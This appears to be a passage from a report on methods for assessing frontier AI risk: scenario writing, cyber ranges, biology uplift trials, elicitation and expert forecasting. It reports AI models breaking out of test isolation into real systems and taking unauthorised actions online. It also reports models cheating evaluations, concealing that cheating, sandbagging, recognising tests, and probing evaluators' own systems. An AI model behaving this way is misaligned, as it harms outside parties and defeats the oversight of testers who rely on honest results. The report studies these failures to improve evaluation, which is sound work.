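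Horizon scanning looks for changes outside the laboratory. On a fixed schedule, staff review new research, product launches and intelligence on criminals and rival states, and ask which register entries each item would add or alter. They then produce a watch list. The usual problem is that hundreds of signals arrive and few of them matter.

Incident reports give firmer evidence because the events have happened, but they cover only what somebody noticed and disclosed. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

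### Dark Speculation: separating the story from the odds

A list of risks based on past events will leave out disasters that have never occurred. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, in which people assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen. They divide catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. They propose a routine for imagining events in the third group and then estimating how much they matter.

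Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. The Treasury describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, specifying the time of day and the direction of the wind, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. The event is fictional, but the detail allows an insurer to count the buildings and workers in the affected area. *Dark Speculation* adds an estimate of likelihood and turns the exercise into a cycle:

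1. An agency writes one detailed account of a catastrophe, setting out the actors, the sequence of events and the context.
2. A separate community of underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks, estimates the probability of the event over a stated period and the losses if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into a revised figure for the whole risk.
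5. It publishes the account and the figures, then writes a new account and repeats the process.

A good account also contains at least one pivotal step, an action by a person or machine without which the catastrophe would not happen. Officials could intervene at that step.

The mathematics behind the proposal is simple at its core. For each type of catastrophe, an analyst who does not speculate in this way underestimates the expected loss by

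(1 − share noticed anyway) × events per year × average loss per event

An event that happens once in 200 years and costs £40 billion has an expected cost of £200 million a year (figures invented for illustration). Without the exercise, an analyst who notices only a quarter of such risks would underestimate that cost by £150 million on average, and would also underestimate how widely losses could vary. The exercise helps most in the early rounds, before casual discussion has identified the same risks. However, the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates, and the basic model assumes that their errors cancel out. If they consistently overestimate, an analyst who skipped the exercise could be closer to the truth.

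They may well overestimate. Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, since more things have to happen. Five independent steps with an even chance each have about a 3 per cent chance of all happening. Yet detail also makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to judge what they can picture easily as more likely. Carpenter and colleagues themselves consider the danger that a regulator will ban or delay a technology because of one exaggerated scenario. They find that this is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

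Carpenter and colleagues reply that underwriters set the odds, not the people who write the scenarios. An underwriter has no stake in a scenario and can give even a terrifying one a probability close to zero. This should reduce the bias that comes from a writer's attachment to the scenario. But underwriters read the same vivid text, so the separation helps only if they become sceptical enough as scenarios become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume this without modelling how it happens. They also analyse the case in which underwriters are as anxious as the writers. Their proposal is a formal model, not a trial, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to run it.

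A group that does so could also ask for the probability first, using a bare outline of the steps, and provide the full story only when it asks about the damage. In the model, more detail makes the damage estimates less noisy but does not change their average.

Other limits are harder to fix. Scenario writers tend to choose dramatic events, or ones that resemble past events. Published scenarios could teach attackers, and a misaligned model could choose harmful actions that people had not foreseen. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though they accept that this makes it harder to pool ideas. They also warn against automatically responding to an imagined catastrophe with the strictest measures.

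### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated cyber test and got into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins it found. In August, the company found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. In all four cases, the model was looking for hidden information in a fictional network. Its instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

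The table lists what each method would probably have flagged beforehand. These judgements rely on hindsight, which makes every method look better than it would have at the time.

| Method | Would probably have flagged | Would probably have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxonomy | Cyber attack and loss of control, as headings | A safety test as the place where harm begins |
| Threat model | A criminal using the model against a company | An attack that nobody intended |
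| Environment, source and capability | A capable model without safeguards at a test site, if the list of environments included test sites | The whole case, if the list covered only customers' uses |
| STPA | An unchecked connection, a false instruction and no live monitoring | How often a model would carry on attacking |
| Red teaming | The model's readiness to carry on, if testers built a suitable exercise | The open connection at the partner's site |
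| Scenario writing with separate estimates | A test that spills into the real world, if somebody thought it dramatic enough to write up | The particular mistake that caused it |
| Incident reports | Little before OpenAI's disclosure | Cases that neither testers nor victims had noticed |

An engineer checking one component at a time would have asked what happens if the network isolation fails, and could have found the misconfiguration. An engineer using STPA would also have treated the instruction to the model as a control action. Telling a model that it has no internet access is harmless if true, but if the model does have access, it now has a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

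Red teaming could easily have found the behaviour with the right exercise, but nobody had designed one. Anthropic said in its September assessment that it had never run a cyber test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

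Incident reporting was quick once it began. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and identified three cases the next day. But the cause given in an early report can be wrong. In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September, it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. A group that had filed the July report under "test security" and closed the entry would have missed the risk from the models' behavior.

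That second risk can arise without a misconfiguration. In August the UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a check for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong. An assessment group should therefore include its own tests in its register.

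### Pruning the list

Together, these methods can easily produce more scenarios than a group has time to test. The group can start by merging scenarios that share a pivotal step and would cause similar damage. Phishing attacks on two kinds of clinic can be one entry because the same defence stops both. Stealing a model and tricking it into ignoring its safeguards need separate entries, even if they lead to the same attack, because better server security prevents only the theft. Merging also avoids double counting when someone later adds up the probabilities.

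The test incidents show how far to merge entries. One outside partner built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated them as a single problem in the supply chain for testing. It makes sense to have one entry for insecure test sites, but the models' recklessness needs another, because the British case would have happened even if every supplier had configured its site correctly.

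The group can then screen the remaining scenarios by the worst harm each could plausibly cause. Screening by likelihood at this stage would rely on guesses and would tend to remove the unprecedented events that the search was meant to find. A harm is plausible if a specialist can describe every step towards it and no step requires something known to be impossible. Without that condition, an imaginative author could turn any scenario into a catastrophe. The group should add up the harm over a year, so that frequent small frauds are not screened out, and check whether a minor event could set off a larger one, as a power failure might disrupt financial markets.

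Finally, the group should record every scenario it merges or drops, with the reason and the evidence that would reopen the question. These entries are invented, and assume a cut-off of £1 billion in yearly harm:

| Scenario | Decision | Reason | Reopen if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model attacks a real company during a cyber test | Dropped | Test sites have no internet connection | A check finds a connection, or testers start to use live access |
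| A model writes fake invoices to small firms | Merged with other payment fraud | The same bank checks stop both | Criminals find a way round those checks |
| A chatbot gives wrong tax advice | Dropped | Worst yearly harm is below the cut-off | The tax authority lets a model decide cases |

The reason in the first entry matters because "no internet connection" is a claim that a technician can test. If the group had written only "unlikely", a later reader would have had nothing to check.

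## Measuring what models can do now

Most entries in a risk register depend on a model having a particular ability, such as breaking into a bank's network or guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Testers check for these abilities in four main ways, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before.

| Rung | What testers do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
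| Question sets | Ask hundreds of questions and score the answers | The model has the knowledge | Whether anyone could put it to use |
| Self-contained tasks | Set one problem and supply tools for solving it | The model has a particular skill | Whether it can combine skills |
| Cyber ranges | Let the model attack a simulated network | The model can carry out a whole attack on a network like this one | How it would fare against defenders who respond |
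| Trials with people | Compare people working with and without the model | The model improves such people's work on this task | What later models or more skilled users could do |

The quick tests help a group decide where to use the slow ones. If a model cannot answer basic questions about virology, there is little point in watching beginners use it in a laboratory for two months.

### Questions and single tasks

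The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience score 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to 60 per cent higher than the experts.

A high test score is strong evidence of a model's knowledge, but weak evidence that the model would help a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

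Self-contained tasks test whether a model can apply its knowledge. In cybersecurity, these are usually capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a website. In biology, the UK AISI has models write laboratory protocols, which it grades on a ten-point scale. A score below five means that an essential component is missing. The institute then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the grades.

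Testing skills separately can show that a model is much better at some than at others. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded every time on self-contained network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent of the time on avoiding detection. An average would have hidden the weakness that matters most against a well-defended target.

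Capture-the-flag tasks are also becoming too easy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the UK AISI's suite on every attempt, including one that takes an expert about 12 hours. By then, the institute had already begun building cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the self-contained challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

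### Whole attacks in a cyber range

In spring 2026 the UK AISI had two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. According to the UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

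Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The results therefore show that a model could complete an intrusion, but they are little evidence of whether it could start one or continue once defenders responded.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional research company, with separate Windows account systems for its corporate, management and research divisions. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. The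 model began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator account.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

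Several conditions favoured the models:

- The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

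Because of the router mistake, the test cannot show whether the models would have got through the outer layer. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the favourable conditions alone were not enough. The evidence that the newer models are much better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could break into a real company.

The models also worked alone, and the institute expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack.

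An official could reasonably conclude that these models, without safeguards, can get through a small, carefully built network on their own if nobody intervenes. Zero Energy did not test whether a security team would notice during the 15 hours of a typical run. An official also cannot tell from the word "hardened" alone whether a model would succeed, since Irregular found in September that GPT-6 Astra could not break into Irregular's own fully hardened targets.

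### Trials with people

Only a trial with people measures uplift, which is how much access to a model improves a person's performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

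Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used a model. At average attendance, participants worked more than 22,000 hours in total, which explains why such trials are rare.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

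There were too few completions to show whether the models helped. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

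Other results point to a modest benefit. Among people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

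The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025. It also shows how much question sets can overstate practical help. The models did well on biology questions, but in the trial they often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source.

The study cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help the same people, or how much the 2025 models would help a trained biologist. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with access to a model never uploaded a picture for it to examine. They also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

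A group that wants up-to-date evidence could keep a site and a protocol ready and repeat the trial with new models. It should record progress through each step as well as final success, because a difference can show up in the earlier steps even when almost everybody fails at the end.

Trials in which people only write a plan are cheaper than laboratory trials and can produce very different results. The UK AISI found that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of people succeeded without a model (an invented figure), those odds would mean about 54 per cent succeeded with one, or 2.7 times as many. That is a large effect, but the laboratory trial found that models helped much less with carrying out a plan.

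### Comparing Chinese open-weight models

The US centre, then called CAISI, used many of the same tests to compare Chinese open-weight models with American ones. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and rated the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

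CAISI combined the benchmarks by adapting a method from educational testing that places models on a common scale according to which tasks they solve. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50 per cent chance, the higher-scoring one has a 75 per cent chance; if the lower-scoring model has a 10 per cent chance, the other has 25 per cent.

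The size of the gap depends on what the testers measure. The UK AISI found that, on cyber tasks alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. CAISI used ExploitBench, a benchmark that records how far a model gets through the stages of turning a software flaw into a working attack. Recording the stages can reveal large differences between models that both fail to finish. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

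CAISI has also measured how widely people use Chinese models and how heavily their answers are censored. It found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. These results matter for commercial influence and propaganda, but low download numbers are much less reassuring about attacks, because a capable gang needs only a single copy of a model.

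When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the Commerce Secretary said it made clear that "American AI dominates". A department with an interest in that conclusion should publish enough of its method for outsiders to check the ranking. A ranking also doesn't show whether the second-place model is dangerous. If the leader can already carry out a serious attack, a model eight months behind may soon do the same, and its users can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

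### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and the fix depends on what the testers left out.

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model can use, and a low cap can hide what the model can do. In the UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8 per cent of the cyber tasks were solved only by models that could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. The length of task that frontier models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

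A low token cap lets testers compare models from different years on equal terms. But a group deciding whether a model is dangerous should test it at several token budgets and report the score at each one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Extra tokens help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as coding. They do not always help, and on a health benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

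**Weak tools.** A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up a task. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40 per cent over a basic set-up, according to the UK AISI's trends report. Testers should therefore try the best scaffold available, including outside ones, and give specialists time to improve it for the task.

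Faults in the test can have the same effect. The UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test-run records that found refusals and broken tools. Testers should separate such runs from real failures, fix the cause and rerun the tests.

**Older checkpoints.** The first version of Mythos Preview that the UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version with the same name completed it in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The group should therefore record the exact version and date with every result, and repeat its most important tests on the version the developer intends to release.

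**Deliberate underperformance.** A model may score below its ability on purpose, because a low score serves its aims or follows its instructions. In 2025 the UK AISI, looking at models released up to October, saw this only when testers prompted it. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to do so.

Nobody has a dependable test for whether a model is deliberately underperforming, though the UK AISI has compared ten detection methods. Testers can briefly train a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. If its score rises far more than such brief training could explain, the model probably already had the ability. Testers can also look for odd patterns, such as failing easy tasks but solving harder ones that need the same skill. Neither check can prove that a model is performing as well as it can.

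### Cheating, test awareness and missing defenders

A model can also score too high by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search of CAISI's records that found models looking up answers online and turning off checks meant to catch faulty code. On one cyber benchmark, models crashed the target server by flooding it with requests instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the automatic scorer counted this as a success. At least 4.8 per cent of all runs on that benchmark succeeded by cheating. If a model with a reported success rate of 20 per cent (an invented figure) cheated that often, counting those runs as failures would lower its rate to about 15 per cent.

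Models try to cheat on tests more often than they succeed. Every model that the UK AISI checked tried to cheat on the institute's cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the lowest rate of attempts was 7.8 per cent of runs, for Mythos Preview, and the highest was 14.1 per cent, for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

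Testers cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. In the UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating. The institute uses an automated monitor to search the records and has people review the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. This gives only a minimum count of cheating, because the monitor can miss cases. Testers can prevent some cheating by stating the rules clearly and closing loopholes in the scoring.

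They should also keep the cheating runs as evidence. When a model attacks the scoring system, evaluators can learn a good deal about how it behaves when it cannot succeed honestly, though little about its skill at the intended task. In one misconfigured task that had no solution, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems.

Internet access makes this harder to manage. The UK AISI allowed it in the 122 runs that included Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, because a capable human attacker would have it too. It is safer to copy the parts of the internet that a task needs into the range, or to let the model reach only approved sites, with a monitor that can stop the run.

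Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 the UK AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to remove identifying clues. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. Test awareness matters more when testing obedience than when a model is performing as well as it can on a hacking task, because a model may obey only because it is being watched. Testers can remove names and old records, then run the same task in versions that look more and less like a test. If behaviour differs between versions, results from the obvious test are a poor guide to real use.

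The lack of active defenders is easier to fix, though it costs more. A group can run each attack twice, once without active defenders and once with a security team or an automated defender that can cut off machines and reset passwords. It should record when the defenders first noticed the attack and how far the model had got by then. The UK AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

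### How many runs are enough

A model's performance varies between attempts, so a test result is a sample. If a model's true success rate on a range is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 26 per cent, so ten failures in a row rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 26 per cent.

The table applies the same reasoning to some real and hypothetical results. Rows where every run had the same outcome give a one-sided limit. The other rows give a two-sided 95 per cent interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

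| Result | Compatible true success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0 to 26% |
| 0 of 50 (hypothetical) | 0 to 6% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower) | 11 to 60% |
| 15 of 50 (hypothetical) | 19 to 44% |
| 6 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 31 to 83% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 78 to 100% |

The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more, in either direction, about 26 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint probably was better, since it also completed a range that no earlier model had, but the ten runs on The Last Ones are weak evidence of an improvement.

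Suppose, as an invented example, that officials will allow a broad release only if testing rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above 10 per cent on a certain range. Ten runs cannot satisfy this rule. Even if the model fails all ten, officials must either restrict it or order more tests. The rule requires at least 29 runs, and with exactly 29 the model must fail every one.

With 50 runs, the model passes if it succeeds at most once, because the upper limit on its success rate is then about 6 per cent for no successes and 9 per cent for one. With two successes, the limit rises to 12 per cent and the model fails. A fairly weak model, with a true success rate of 2 per cent, would pass about three times in four. If officials instead cleared any model that failed all ten of ten runs, one with a true success rate of 20 per cent would pass about one time in nine.

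The right limit on the success rate depends on how many times an attacker can try. At a true success rate of 5 per cent, 20 independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who can quietly start again after each failure is therefore dangerous at a much lower success rate than one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

More runs are affordable, since 50 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Time is the tighter constraint. At 15.4 hours each, 50 consecutive runs would take 32 days, longer than the 30 days of early access in the American order, so a group needs several copies of its range to run tests in parallel. It can also use optstop, a free tool from the UK AISI that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

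Repeating one test cannot show how a model would do on another network. In fifty runs on Zero Energy, the model would face the same router mistake and missing password protection every time. Once a group has a precise result for one range, it will usually learn more by changing the layout, software versions and defences, and running the model a few times on each variant.

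## Getting estimates from experts and forecasters

Testing a model cannot show how many gangs will try an attack next year, or how likely a beginner who has learned to grow a virus is to release one. Records can fill some of these gaps, since police and insurers know roughly how many firms paid a ransom last year. Governments have to rely on judgement when an event has never happened, when AI has changed conditions so much that old figures no longer apply, or when a decision is due before anyone can collect the data.

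An official who clears a model for release has made a judgement about its risks, even if nobody writes it down. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine experts' probability estimates. Its main advantage over an informal meeting is that it records estimates and the reasons for them. Others can then challenge both, use the estimates in a model of harm, and eventually score them against what happened.

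### Writing the question

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change experts' estimates. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict, made a subtler mistake in its continuing survey of AI experts. It asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, then reported the average answer as the probability of rapid progress. If every respondent expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress", the average answer is 25 per cent, even if none of them thinks a majority could choose it. The institute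 revised its report after readers objected, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

A usable question specifies an event, a threshold, a date and a way of deciding whether the event happened. "How likely is an AI attack on the grid?" specifies none of these adequately. A better version might be "How likely is it that, by 31 December 2028, a cyber attack in which the attacker used an AI model will have cut power to at least 100,000 British homes for 24 hours, as judged by the energy regulator?"

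### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions and background material.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and arguments, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop moving.

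Anonymity makes it harder for a senior official to set the answer for the whole room, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

*Prioritizing risks from AI* used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel went through three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual at more than 10 per cent. But either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses counted as a catastrophe. A wave of AI-enabled fraud could meet the financial test without killing anyone, so a government could not compare the result with a limit on deaths. It would have to ask experts about deaths and financial losses separately.

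The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that adds open discussion and does not require consensus. Participants research the question and give a private first estimate. They then see one another's figures, discuss them and give a private second estimate. The facilitator combines the second estimates.

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used IDEA to estimate how likely a government-led project is to build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that the system appears in the United States by the end of 2035. They listed 82 candidates for the panel and invited 26. Eleven took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Pentagon and the CIA.

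The online workshop took three hours. It began with training in how to express uncertainty, because most policy experts have never had to put a range around a probability. Participants then entered their estimates and reasons in an app, which later revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms. Next they saw data on 35 past American innovations, which showed that the government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of the important AI developments. After a discussion with a facilitator from RAND, they gave their final figures.

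The average final estimate was 34 per cent. Forecasters averaged 28 per cent and policy experts 40 per cent. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11 to 61 per cent. As a check on consistency, participants also estimated the probability of each of five separate ways the government might lead the project. For seven of the 11 participants, these five estimates added up exactly to their overall estimate.

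The discussion had little effect on the estimates. Eight participants said the historical data had raised theirs, but the first estimates still explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones, and the average range was slightly wider at the end. Three hours may be too short, or the disagreement may not have come from facts that one side had and the other lacked, which would be useful for a government to know. The discussion did reveal that several people had overlooked an assumption in a question about military control, so their first answers to it were invalid. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* acknowledges that IDEA is too new for anyone to have assessed its accuracy over long periods.

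### Cooke's classical model

IDEA normally gives every participant equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, in which experts earn their weight by answering test questions. The organiser knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 95 per cent chance. The weight is then

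weight = calibration score × information score

An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets a weight of zero.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers will fall into them. Call these expected shares *p* and the shares that actually occurred *s*. The gap between them is

D = Σ *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

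With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The information score measures how much narrower the expert's ranges are than a flat spread over all plausible values. Narrower ranges raise an expert's information score, but they lower the calibration score if too many true values fall outside them.

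In this invented example, three experts answer ten questions:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 64% |
| B, fairly precise | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 36% |
| C, very precise | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.3% |

C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so C has almost no influence. In an ordinary meeting, C might well have sounded the most knowledgeable.

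Good test questions are hard to write for AI risk, but an assessment group can draw them from its own unpublished test results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues took a similar approach, asking 77 people to predict the results of the mid-2025 biology laboratory trial and scoring them on 12 questions. The 15 most accurate put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole sample. That difference is small compared with the spread of opinion, since the middle half of the sample gave estimates from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

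People who are good at predicting a trial's result may not be much better at judging the risk of catastrophe. Cooke's weights are easier to defend for quantities that resemble the test questions, such as how many days hospitals take to fix a serious software flaw. Equal weights are safer for estimating the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic, unless someone shows that skill on the test questions carries over.

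### Combining the numbers

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 per cent. The other common method averages the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)^(1/3)

Here the odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The cube root of their product is 0.0104, which converts back to a probability of about 1 per cent. If the attack would cost £10 billion, the expected yearly loss is £370 million using the mean of the probabilities and about £100 million using the geometric mean of the odds.

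The choice should depend on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories, for instance about whether criminals will steal the model, and the group thinks each theory equally likely, the chance of an attack is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, because there is a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10 per cent. If all three are instead reading the same evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of the odds is better, because errors of that kind cancel when multiplied. Neither formula is appropriate if the expert who estimated 10 per cent has seen intelligence that the other two have not. The group should then share the intelligence, if it can, and ask for new estimates.

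Each method is vulnerable to a different kind of extreme answer:

| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 1% |

A single very low estimate can cut the geometric mean of the experts' answers tenfold, and an estimate of zero makes it zero. The arithmetic mean has a different weakness, since one very high estimate can dominate it. Neither kind of outlier has much effect on the median, even when the lone expert is right.

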